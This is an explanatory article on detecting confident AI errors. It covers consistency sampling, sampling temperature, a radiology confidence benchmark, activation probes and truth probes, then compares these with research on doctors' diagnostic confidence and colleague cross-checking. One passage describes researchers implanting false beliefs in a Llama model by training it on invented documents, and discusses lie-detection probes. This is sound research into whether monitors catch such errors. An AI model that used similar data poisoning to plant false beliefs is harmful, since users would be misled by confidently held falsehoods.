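| Chance of the wrong answer on each attempt | All 5 samples agree on it | All 15 samples agree on it |
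|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 33% | 4% |
| 95% | 77% | 46% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% |

More samples help a lot with the second row but only a little with the last. The same arithmetic applies to right answers. If the model gives the right answer 80% of the time, a rule that requires five identical answers withholds it about two-thirds of the time, which helps explain why consistency rules can reduce coverage so much.

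Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these *self-consistent errors* in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions.

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the total. In an invented example, a small model makes 200 varying errors and 50 self-consistent ones, while a large model makes 50 of each. The large model makes fewer errors overall, but a check that catches every varying error would catch only 50% of them, compared with 80% of the small model's.

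The tests cover models from 2024, so they don't establish that the trend continues among today's best models. However, the two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues also missed many errors by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they compared equal-sized sets of varying and self-consistent errors.

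| Signal | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-critique | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three on varying errors and the worst on self-consistent ones. This is again largely by construction, because an error that never varies has entropy close to zero. Scores can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary and so look more suspect than the errors.

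The self-critique row is more useful to an operator. Here the model reread its answer, and the signal was the probability it gave to the answer being "true". On TriviaQA this signal reached 0.68 to 0.75 for self-consistent errors, so a model will sometimes give a lower probability to "true" when checking an answer it always gives. Self-critique could therefore catch some errors that consistency sampling misses.

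Another possibility is to ask a different model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

### How sampling temperature hides doubt

Whether an error counts as self-consistent also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour the more probable options. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

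Suppose the first token decides the answer, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives the wrong option a probability of 80% and the right one 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 94% and 6%, and the chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer rises from about 4% to about 40%. The model's underlying uncertainty hasn't changed, but the samples are much less likely to show it. In practice, Simhi and colleagues likewise found that semantic entropy classified more errors as certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

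This may matter more for large models. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examined Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, measuring how much probability a model gives to the right answer when it commits to a wrong one. In 16% to 47% of errors by instruction-tuned models, the right answer had substantial probability, and this share rose with model size.

That is compatible with the finding that self-consistent errors make up a growing share of the total, because 15 samples at a low temperature will often miss even a substantial alternative, such as one with 20% probability. An operator looking for errors should therefore sample at a temperature of about 1, even if the product uses a lower one. This will reveal more of the model's uncertainty, but the samples will also disagree more often on questions the model gets right.

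### Radiology answers scored by confidence

Most of these experiments use short trivia questions. RadLE 2.0 (2026), a benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests confidence on radiology cases, where mistakes can harm patients. For each case, the model gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or says that it doesn't know. A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong. "I don't know" scores zero.

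The lab released its first results before the full paper. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 on the 200 cases. The best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

The models' diagnoses have improved quickly. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% of cases right on the first version of the benchmark, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists. On the second version, Gemini had the highest accuracy of any model and was almost level with the radiologists, but its overall score was no higher than Fable's 758. Since the accuracies were so close, most of the gap between Gemini's overall score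 and the radiologists' must exist because Gemini was too sure when wrong, not sure enough when right, or too reluctant to say "I don't know".

Several leading models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Open-weight models and models built for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The research team says several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

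The score is a better guide than accuracy for choosing a model, but a hospital can't use it to predict how many confident errors to expect. With 10 points available per case, a model could score about 760 by getting 76 cases right at full confidence and declining the other 124, or by getting 138 right and 62 wrong, all at full confidence. The first model would be safe but would leave most of the work to radiologists. The second model's 62 errors would pass any confidence threshold.

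The benchmark also has an index for whether a model hands cases to a human when it should, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on it. This index is closer to what flagging requires. But RadLE measures confidence at the time of the diagnosis, not whether the model would keep the diagnosis if asked to check it.

### When thresholds work

A threshold works best when most of a model's errors are guesses and the score reflects the guessing. The made-up answers of Apple's model to false-premise questions fit this description, as do the varying errors on which semantic entropy had an AUROC of at least 0.82. A threshold works poorly on errors that come from a firm false belief. An operator can't tell from the score alone which kind a model makes, so someone has to check a sample of the confident answers against the truth.

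That sample may have to be large. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the answers above a threshold are wrong, an operator would need to check about 300 of them and find no errors. If the threshold lets through only 28% of answers, as the rule for Apple's model did, collecting 300 answers takes more than 1,000 questions.

The operator should also repeat the test whenever the model changes. For example, Mistral's errors had much higher token probabilities after instruction tuning, so a threshold chosen for the base version would miss far more of the tuned version's errors.

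Finally, something else has to handle the questions whose answers are withheld. A phone app could send them to a web search or a larger model, so withholding 72% of its answers might be tolerable. A hospital that sent 72% of its scans back to radiologists would save at most 28% of the reading, and the errors left in that 28% would be the ones the model made most consistently.

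## Probes that read a model's internal state

Stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement across samples all come from a model's output, and a wrong answer that the model gives every time can score as well as a right one on all three. A probe instead reads the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text. If right and wrong answers produce different activations, a probe could find errors that the model states with complete confidence. Researchers disagree about how often this works when the model has made an honest mistake.

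### How to build a probe

Most probes are *linear*, which means they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, built typical linear probes to detect wrong answers to questions from FinQA, a collection that requires calculations from company filings. Three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 of these questions. For each answer, Wang averaged the activations at one layer across all the answer's tokens, which gave roughly 4,000 numbers. A program labelled each answer right or wrong by checking it against an answer key.

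The next step is to fit a logistic regression, which gives each answer a score p between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. If wrong answers are labeled 1, fitting the probe means finding the w and b that give high scores to the wrong answers in the training data and low scores to the right ones.

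The builder also has to choose a layer, usually by comparing probes on examples kept out of training. In Wang's comparison, the AUROC rose from about 0.7 at the input to 0.76–0.79 two-thirds of the way through the network, then levelled off.

The last step is to set the threshold for flagging an answer. Youden's rule, a common choice, picks the threshold that maximises the share of errors flagged minus the share of right answers flagged. This difference doesn't depend on how rare errors are. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a threshold that flags 80% of the errors and 20% of the right answers sends a reviewer 80 errors and 180 false alarms.

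A trained probe adds almost no computation to running a model, but it requires access to the model's activations. Its AUROC also needs a fair baseline for comparison. When Wang trained a probe on a copy of a model with random weights, which had learned nothing about accounting, the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.625 by using surface features of the text.

The labels determine what a probe detects. Wang's labels marked answers as right or wrong, so that probe detects false answers. The probe on Gemma learned to predict how the model would judge its own answer. Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Even a perfect probe of this kind would miss an error that the model repeats every time. Deception probes are meant to detect lies. *Stress-Testing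 LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for example, defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's usual answer. It excludes honest errors by discarding questions on which the usual answer is wrong.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

A probe can be nearly perfect at one task and useless at a similar-sounding one. For *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, each step a separate turn in a conversation. In some versions they replaced the answer at one step with a wrong one, for example by adding two numbers instead of multiplying them, and carried the wrong value into the later steps. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

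The probe learned to distinguish clean contexts from corrupted ones. Goel and colleagues then calculated two AUROCs:

- The *detection* AUROC is the chance that a random corrupted context scores higher than a random clean one. It was above 0.98 for all five variants.
- The *failure-prediction* AUROC uses only corrupted contexts. It is the chance that a context in which the planted error turned a right final answer into a wrong one scores higher than a context in which it did not. It was between 0.47 and 0.53.

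The two results are compatible because the probe fired on 96% to 100% of corrupted contexts, so its score can't distinguish the ones that will lead to errors. The models' stated confidence was no more informative, because it collapsed to the two ends of the scale and error rates were similar at both.

The failure-prediction result is based on little data, though. The paper's percentages for Qwen3-4B are consistent with a test of 86 problems, of which the model solved 25 without a planted error, so at most 25 could count as failures. With numbers that small, chance alone can move an AUROC by 0.1. Under the paper's formula, the comparison group includes problems that the model got wrong with or without the planted error. The AUROC therefore measures how well the probe predicts that a planted error will turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which is narrower than predicting a wrong final answer.

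Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger three kinds of repair. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 corrupted problems.

| Repair | What happens when the probe fires | Answers rescued | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | The model receives an instruction to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Replace-prior | The model redoes the previous step from scratch | 21 | 16 |
| Branch-and-pick | The model writes several versions of the next step, and the system keeps the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 |

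Replace-prior had the largest net gain, but it broke almost as many answers as it fixed, probably because these models are poor at arithmetic and often got the redone step wrong. Branch-and-pick was safer, and on Llama-3.1-8B it fixed four answers and broke none, but it used about ten times as much computation. Because all 65 problems contained a planted error, the counts don't include any harm a repair might do after a false alarm on a sound calculation.

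None of the planted errors was a mistake the model had made and believed. A model that can multiply has information that conflicts with a context that treats 3 × 3 as 6, and the probe may be detecting that conflict. A model that believed 3 × 3 was 6 would have no such conflict. Near-perfect detection of planted errors is therefore very weak evidence that a probe would find errors the model believes.

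### The case that models encode the truth

One side of the dispute holds that a model often contains the right answer even when it gives a wrong one, a view that *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) helped popularise. If so, a probe could catch a confident error by detecting the right answer in the model's internal state.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or who married whom, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They paired right answers with wrong answers to the same question and counted how often each method scored the right one higher. A probe outperformed both the token probabilities and the models' own true-or-false judgments by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

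For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model had not produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list. But ranking several answers to one question is easier than flagging an error, because an operator usually has a single answer, and its score has to be comparable with scores for different questions.

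Wang's study is closer to what an operator needs. It counted an answer as confident if eight further samples all matched it, and between 15% and 23% of these confident answers were wrong. In detecting errors among the confident answers, the probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77. The best output signal, chosen from several token-probability measures and the model's own true-or-false judgment, had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.62.

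About 230 of 1,000 confident answers from Qwen3-8B would be wrong. A reviewer who read the 50 answers that the probe ranked as most suspect would find about 40 of these errors. Reading the top 300 would turn up about 135 errors and 165 false alarms, and would miss about 95 errors.

Probes have a much smaller advantage over output signals when a study doesn't separate out the confident answers. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong error detector from the question, the answer, the token probabilities and repeated samples, then added activations. This raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on one cybersecurity task, where the detector was already almost perfect, and by 0.039 on another. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that simple measures of output confidence beat probes in every model it tested above 410 million parameters.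 In Wang's FinQA results, the probe led a trained combination of output signals by 0.02 to 0.08 on all answers and by 0.11 to 0.16 on the confident ones.

It is also unclear whether the probe was detecting falsehood. A second probe, which used activations from before the model had written anything, did nearly as well on the confident answers, at 0.70 to 0.73. Since no answer existed yet, this second probe was presumably estimating how likely the model was to fail on each question.

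Much of that information may not be specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used one model's activations to predict whether a different model would answer a question correctly, and this usually worked about as well as using the second model's own activations. Among questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in maths. A probe that mostly measures difficulty will tend to miss errors on questions that look easy.

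### The case that a sincere error looks like a correct answer

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that a model's internal state often lacks the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones. The opposing view is that activations reflect what the model treats as true.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, propose a mechanism. A model that has learned to associate Barack Obama with Chicago can use that association to complete a true sentence about where Obama taught law, and also a false one about where Obama was born. The process of recall is much the same in both cases. (The paper's own example of a true sentence is that Obama studied in Chicago, which is itself wrong.)

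To test the idea, the researchers gave two open models about 12,300 sentences to complete. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. When a model's answer was wrong and the block changed its predictions more than it did for the average right answer, they classed the error as *associated*. They classed the other errors, which were closer to guesses, as *unassociated*. The table shows how well two signals separated each kind of error from right answers.

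| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The sorting method explains some of the difference, since it selects errors that resemble right answers in one respect. But the probes in the "associated" columns did poorly even though they were trained specifically on that kind of error. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes overall, but about 29% of its mistakes on the best-known subjects, which are presumably the ones people ask about most.

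A more direct test is to give a model a false belief and see how a probe scores it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, such as that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F rather than 350°F. Unless the claim was absurd, the model usually kept to it even when told to scrutinise its beliefs or when another model argued against it, so these were endorsed errors. A standard truth probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, mostly scored the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false.

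The same probe scored false claims as true when the researchers merely stated them in the model's instructions, even though the model easily gave them up under pressure. The probe may therefore be tracking what fits the context. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test, implanting 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model. They trained a probe to tell true from false on all the topics except one, which they used for testing. The probe caught most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data and three of five about earlier events. It may also have relied on a quirk of the invented documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than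 ordinary web pages do. A false belief learned from ordinary text wouldn't come with that clue.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, restarted the reasoning model Qwen3-8B from many points in its wrong solutions to hard maths problems, to see whether it could still reach the right answer. At a cut-off of 0.5, a probe trained on final answers missed 47% of errors where the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested. It missed 81% of errors where one step had put the right answer out of reach, and a similar share on problems the model almost never solved from the start. A probe with a different training design reversed the order of the first two kinds of error, so the pattern doesn't depend on the activations alone.

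The two sides' results differ less than their claims do. Wang's probes scored 0.70 to 0.77 on confident errors, and the best ones in Cheang and colleagues' study scored 0.63 to 0.69 on associated errors. The studies also looked at different kinds of mistake. In 38% to 53% of Wang's confident errors, the model had written down all the right figures and then combined them wrongly. A model that slips in a calculation can often do it correctly, so its activations may reflect some conflict, while a firm false association may produce no such conflict.

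A decisive experiment would train a probe to separate wrong answers that a model affirms when it checks them from right answers that it also affirms. Wang comes closest. A reviewer who checked the top-ranked 20% of all Qwen3-8B's answers found 40% of the confident errors when the answers were ranked by the probe, and 23% when they were ranked by the model's own verdict. But Wang doesn't report how many errors the model affirmed.

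### Hallucination probes on long answers

In a long answer, one invented citation can sit among dozens of accurate details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. To produce the labels, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each item and marked whether it found support. The researchers also tried adding LoRA, a small set of trainable changes to the model's own weights, which improves detection but can alter what the model writes. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

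| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, not used in training | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems, not used in training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On the long factual answers, the LoRA probe caught 72% of invented items at a threshold that also flagged 10% of genuine ones. In an answer with 80 genuine items and 20 invented ones, it would catch about 14 of the inventions, miss the other 6, and wrongly flag 8 genuine items.

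The labels are also imperfect. In a test with planted mistakes, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Such labelling errors affect both what the probes learned and how accurately the researchers could score them.

These are the best results for probes on realistic text, but they don't settle the dispute. Obeso and colleagues did not separate confident inventions from hesitant ones. Invented names are also likely to be the unassociated kind of error, which Cheang and colleagues found easy to detect. The method is not designed to detect false relationships between real things, such as a real drug paired with the wrong disease.

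Obeso and colleagues also had the system stop and say "I don't know" whenever the probe's score for a token crossed a threshold. On SimpleQA, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the probe, accuracy rose on the questions the model still answered, but it lost about half of its correct answers when the threshold was set to reduce false ones meaningfully.

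### Using a probe on a new subject

The good results on medicine and maths suggest that a probe can transfer to subjects it wasn't trained on, but other probes have failed when the questions changed much less. FinQA and TAT-QA are both sets of questions about company reports. When Wang trained a probe on one and tested it on the other, the AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, which usually left the probe worse than the output signals it was supposed to improve on.

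A transferred probe can be systematically wrong. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on some early layers were almost perfect on simple factual statements but had an AUROC near 0 when "not" was added to the same kind of statement, meaning they got true and false backwards. Probes on middle layers didn't have this problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset with a different structure. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the information was present, but the TruthfulQA probes used the wrong direction to read it.

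Varied training data helps probes work more widely. In the same study, training on three datasets together improved transfer to other datasets by 23 to 42 percentage points for the models with published figures. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a probe trained on every kind of truthfulness in its collection did well on all of them, while some probes trained on a single kind failed on others. Obeso and colleagues' probes may have transferred well partly because they were trained on about 25,000 varied answers.

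Anyone who applies a probe to a new subject still needs checked answers from that subject to test it on, and should score the confident errors separately.

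## Doctors who reconsider their own diagnoses

Researchers can't train a probe on a doctor as they can on an AI model, so the easiest check on a diagnosis is the doctor's own doubt. They have studied this check by comparing doctors' confidence with their accuracy and by inviting doctors to reconsider diagnoses they had already made.

### Confidence on easy and hard cases

In 2013 Ashley Meyer, a cognitive psychologist in Houston, and colleagues published an experiment in which 118 American general internists, doctors who treat adults for a wide range of illnesses, diagnosed four written cases. Two were easier and two were harder. CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, an interview with two of the researchers, describes one case of each kind. In the easier one, a 60-year-old man had cramping abdominal pain, anaemia, weight loss and hidden blood in his stool. In the harder one, a 68-year-old man had fever,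 fatigue, aching joints and shoulder pain, but no swelling.

The doctors received each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and the definitive test. After each stage they named up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive test, they also listed any help they wanted, such as more tests, a second opinion or reference books.

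| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence (0 to 10) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

Accuracy was almost 50 percentage points lower on the harder cases than on the easier ones, but confidence was less than one point lower on the scale. About two thirds of the errors came from the harder cases, yet a rule that sent low-confidence diagnoses to a colleague would barely have distinguished those cases from the easier ones.

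Some accounts of the experiment overstate this result. Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013) reported that confidence was not associated with case difficulty, but the small drop in confidence on harder cases was statistically significant. Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, told CRICO that doctors failed to seek help when they most needed it. More confident doctors did ask for fewer tests, but the doctors asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases, so they had noticed some of the difficulty.

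*Calibrating how doctors think and seek information to minimise errors in diagnosis* (Meyer and Singh, 2016) explains how overconfidence can keep doctors from discovering their errors. An overconfident doctor may ask the patient fewer questions, read less of the record and order fewer tests, and so is less likely to find evidence against the diagnosis. Help that depends on the doctor having doubts therefore misses many of the cases that need it, because the doctor never collected the information that would have raised those doubts. Even when doctors in the 2013 experiment received more results, they tended to keep their diagnoses and stay overconfident.

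Two harder cases are weak evidence for a general claim, and a doctor who writes 6 out of 10 may not mean a 60% chance of being right. But confidence also changed little from case to case in a recent study, *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*. Average confidence on the seven cases ranged from 6.1 to 7.2 out of 10, while the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70%. On the case that most participants got wrong, average confidence was 6.3.

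### How often doctors know they need help

In 2005, Charles Friedman and colleagues measured how many individual errors come with doubt, which averages for whole cases don't show. They studied 72 medical students, 72 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists, each of whom diagnosed nine cases from a set of 36. The cases were difficult. According to *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005), the descriptions often left out the biopsy or scan that would have led directly to the answer. Participants then rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to ask for further help, and the researchers used this rating as a measure of confidence.

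The published percentages imply these numbers for every 100 cases:

| | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, doctor would seek help | 41 | 37 |
| Wrong, doctor confident | 15 | 13 |
| Right, doctor would seek help | 22 | 23 |
| Right, doctor confident | 22 | 27 |

Residents' doubts were a better guide to their errors here than Meyer's averages might suggest. Giving them help whenever they wanted it would have covered about three quarters of their wrong diagnoses. It would also have covered about half of their correct ones, so wanting help was only a weak sign of error. Residents were wrong in 65% of the cases where they wanted help, compared with 56% of all cases. When they were confident, they were still wrong 41% of the time.

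Faculty made more correct diagnoses than residents but were hardly better at knowing when they were right. They judged this correctly in 64% of cases, compared with 63% for residents. Students did so in 78%, but mainly because the cases were far too hard for them and they knew it. The overall accuracy of 40% implies that students got about 26% of the cases right, so a student who asked for help every time would have been right to do so in about 74% of cases.

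Friedman was interested in whether software that advises doctors should offer advice unasked. He told Today's Hospitalist that always waiting for the doctor to ask was probably a poor design. But he also warned that unneeded advice can lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, which matters when doctors doubt half of the diagnoses they get right.

*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, a later experiment with internal medicine residents, found an even weaker link between errors and requests for help. Residents wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. They didn't want help with about a third of the cases they got wrong. Yet they rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and more effortful, by 0.67 and 0.81 standard deviations. They apparently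 sensed that these cases were harder, but this had little effect on whether they wanted help.

*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, 2025) reviewed 77 studies. Only 33 had analysed calibration, and they gave little evidence that doctors' confidence matches their accuracy. Some found overconfidence and others underconfidence. Experience did not reliably improve calibration, although experienced doctors seemed better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence.

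The review suggests that doctors' confidence can differ from their accuracy because accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information they gather, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information. In one study, doctors became more confident when they received extra details that had no diagnostic value. Doctors at academic hospitals were better calibrated in Meyer's experiment, and feedback may be why. Meyer and Singh suggest that these doctors learn the outcomes of their cases more often and sooner, but nobody has established that this explains the difference.

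Most studies in the review used written cases, which may not accurately reflect confidence in practice. Nurses in one study were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies, so the count of 77 is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence.

### A second look at 745 diagnoses

If doctors don't ask for help, someone could still ask them to reconsider their diagnoses. Researchers at McMaster University in Canada tried this in an experiment published in 2015. They gave 47 residents 16 written cases, each with one correct diagnosis, and told them to work quickly. The residents had 20 minutes for the whole set but took 26 on average.

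The researchers then asked the residents to go through all 16 cases again, carefully reconsidering the evidence before confirming or changing each diagnosis. Half of the residents could reread the full case, while the other half saw only the patient's main complaint and a photograph.

Residents had spent an average of 97 seconds reading each case the first time. They spent 17 seconds on the second look. Of 745 diagnoses, they revised 60, and the mean score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. The table shows which diagnoses they changed. (The paper's subtotals differ from its totals by one or two.)

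| First diagnosis | Number | Revised | Mean score of revised diagnoses, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly wrong | 158 | 28 | 0 → 0.50 |
| Partly right | 279 | 28 | 1 → 1.14 |
| Right | 309 | 6 | 2 → about 1.2 |

The residents kept 130 of the 158 wholly wrong diagnoses, so 82% were endorsed errors. They revised the other 28, but the new diagnoses had a mean score of 0.50, or 14 points in total, so at most seven were right.

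Residents had some insight into their mistakes. The diagnoses they revised had originally scored 0.64 on average, compared with 1.25 for the ones they kept, and only six of those revised had been fully right. A change of mind therefore raised few false alarms, much like Gemma's occasional "no" when it checked its trivia answers. But residents kept almost nine in ten of the diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right.

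The researchers' explanation is that people who lack the knowledge to make a diagnosis also lack the knowledge to see that theirs is wrong. Residents who know the disease tend to get the case right the first time, and those who don't know it have no new knowledge to use when they reconsider. The researchers cite a study of psychology students, who got 66% of general knowledge questions right when they answered immediately but only 4% of those they put off and revised.

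That may be right, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Seventeen seconds leaves little time for reflection, the residents couldn't look anything up, and no patient depended on the answer. Residents who knew the right disease but made little effort on the second pass could have produced much the same numbers. Those who could reread the full case made more revisions, apparently 38 of the 60, but this didn't improve their accuracy, which does favour the researchers' explanation.

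The researchers also inferred confidence from how seldom the residents changed their minds, rather than measuring it directly. Third-year residents revised 5% of their diagnoses and first-year residents 10%, although the third-years' initial diagnoses were not significantly better. The third-years' confidence may have grown faster than their skill, or they may only have been less willing to go through the cases again.

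More demanding exercises don't always do better. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, participants kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases even after a structured exercise, and were as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Aiyer and colleagues conclude that asking doctors to reflect without guidance does not seem to improve accuracy or calibration.

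### Missing knowledge or faulty reasoning

The McMaster researchers' explanation is part of a long dispute about why doctors make diagnostic errors. Many researchers think doctors usually know enough but reason badly. The evidence for this comes largely from reviews of real mistakes. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examined 100 errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of them. The most common was *premature closure*, in which a doctor reaches a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. Inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

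Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, take the other side. They argue that errors come from a lack of access to the right knowledge, and that slow, deliberate thinking produces errors as well as fast intuition. In several experiments, telling doctors to be systematic and thorough made them no more accurate than telling them to go fast. Correct diagnoses also tended to take less time than wrong ones, though that may only mean that easy cases are quick. (Norman's research chair also funded the McMaster experiment, so the two are not independent.)

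Hindsight is a serious problem for reviews of past errors. In one experiment, specialists in diagnostic error looked for biases in accounts of cases where two diagnoses were equally likely. They found twice as many biases when they learned that the doctor had chosen the wrong diagnosis, although the reasoning was the same. They also barely agreed on which biases were present. A medical record also may not show whether a doctor failed to consider a disease out of haste or because they had never learned about it, so a reviewer could easily mistake missing knowledge for premature closure.

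Other reviews attribute more errors to knowledge. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, which examined malpractice claims, found failures of judgment in 79% of 181 errors and failures of knowledge in 48%. One error could have several causes, and the reviewers knew how the lawsuits had ended. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, doctors got 52 of 111 diagnoses wrong. The main reason was inadequate knowledge in the case of high blood pressure with a hormonal cause, and premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too soon) in the case of an adrenal tumour.

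Experiments with written cases have a different weakness. They often supply all the important findings, so a doctor can't make the mistake of not looking for one, which is common in practice. In the malpractice study, 55% of the errors involved not ordering an appropriate test, and 42% involved an inadequate history or examination.

Meyer and Singh discuss an experiment that did test information gathering, in which general practitioners questioned simulated patients who might have lung cancer. Although the doctors had no specific time limit, they often failed to ask about key symptoms that the patients hadn't volunteered. When they did uncover these symptoms, they were more likely to investigate. This suggests that many of them knew what the symptoms meant but hadn't asked about them.

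The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because "lack of access" to knowledge can describe both a doctor who never learned about a disease and one who knows it well but doesn't think of it. The second doctor's error might also count as premature closure. As with language models, the distinction matters when choosing a check, since a reminder might be enough for the second doctor but not for the first. Researchers could tell the two apart by quizzing doctors afterwards about the diseases they missed.

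## A second doctor looks at every case

A colleague may notice a mistake that the first doctor can't see. A hospital can have a second doctor look at every case, even when the first has no doubts and hasn't asked for help.

### Cross-checking in French emergency departments

Emergency doctors often manage their patients alone. In a pilot study, Yonathan Freund of the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris and colleagues found fewer medical errors when more than one doctor took part in a patient's care. They then tested regular review by other doctors in the CHARMED trial and published the results in *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018).

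In six French emergency departments, doctors met in pairs three times a day. Each doctor briefly described all their current patients, including the main findings, the treatment so far and the plan, and the other gave feedback. According to ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency doctors, the median session took nine minutes and covered seven patients. A research technician arranged the meetings at set times, so they didn't depend on a doctor feeling unsure or asking for help.

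The trial used a *crossover* design, in which each department spent ten days with cross-checking and ten days without it, in random order and about a month apart. The researchers could then compare each department with itself, so differences between hospitals were less likely to distort the result. The gap was meant to let the habit of consulting colleagues fade in departments that started with cross-checking.

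The researchers took a random sample of 14 adult patients from each day, which gave 840 patients with cross-checking and 840 without. They looked for two kinds of *adverse event*: serious adverse events, in which an error harmed the patient, and near misses, in which an error could have caused harm but did not, either by luck or because someone stepped in. Under the trial's protocol, a doctor in each department screened the records, and two experts independently judged any record that showed signs of a problem. The reviewers were not supposed to know which records came from the cross-checking periods.

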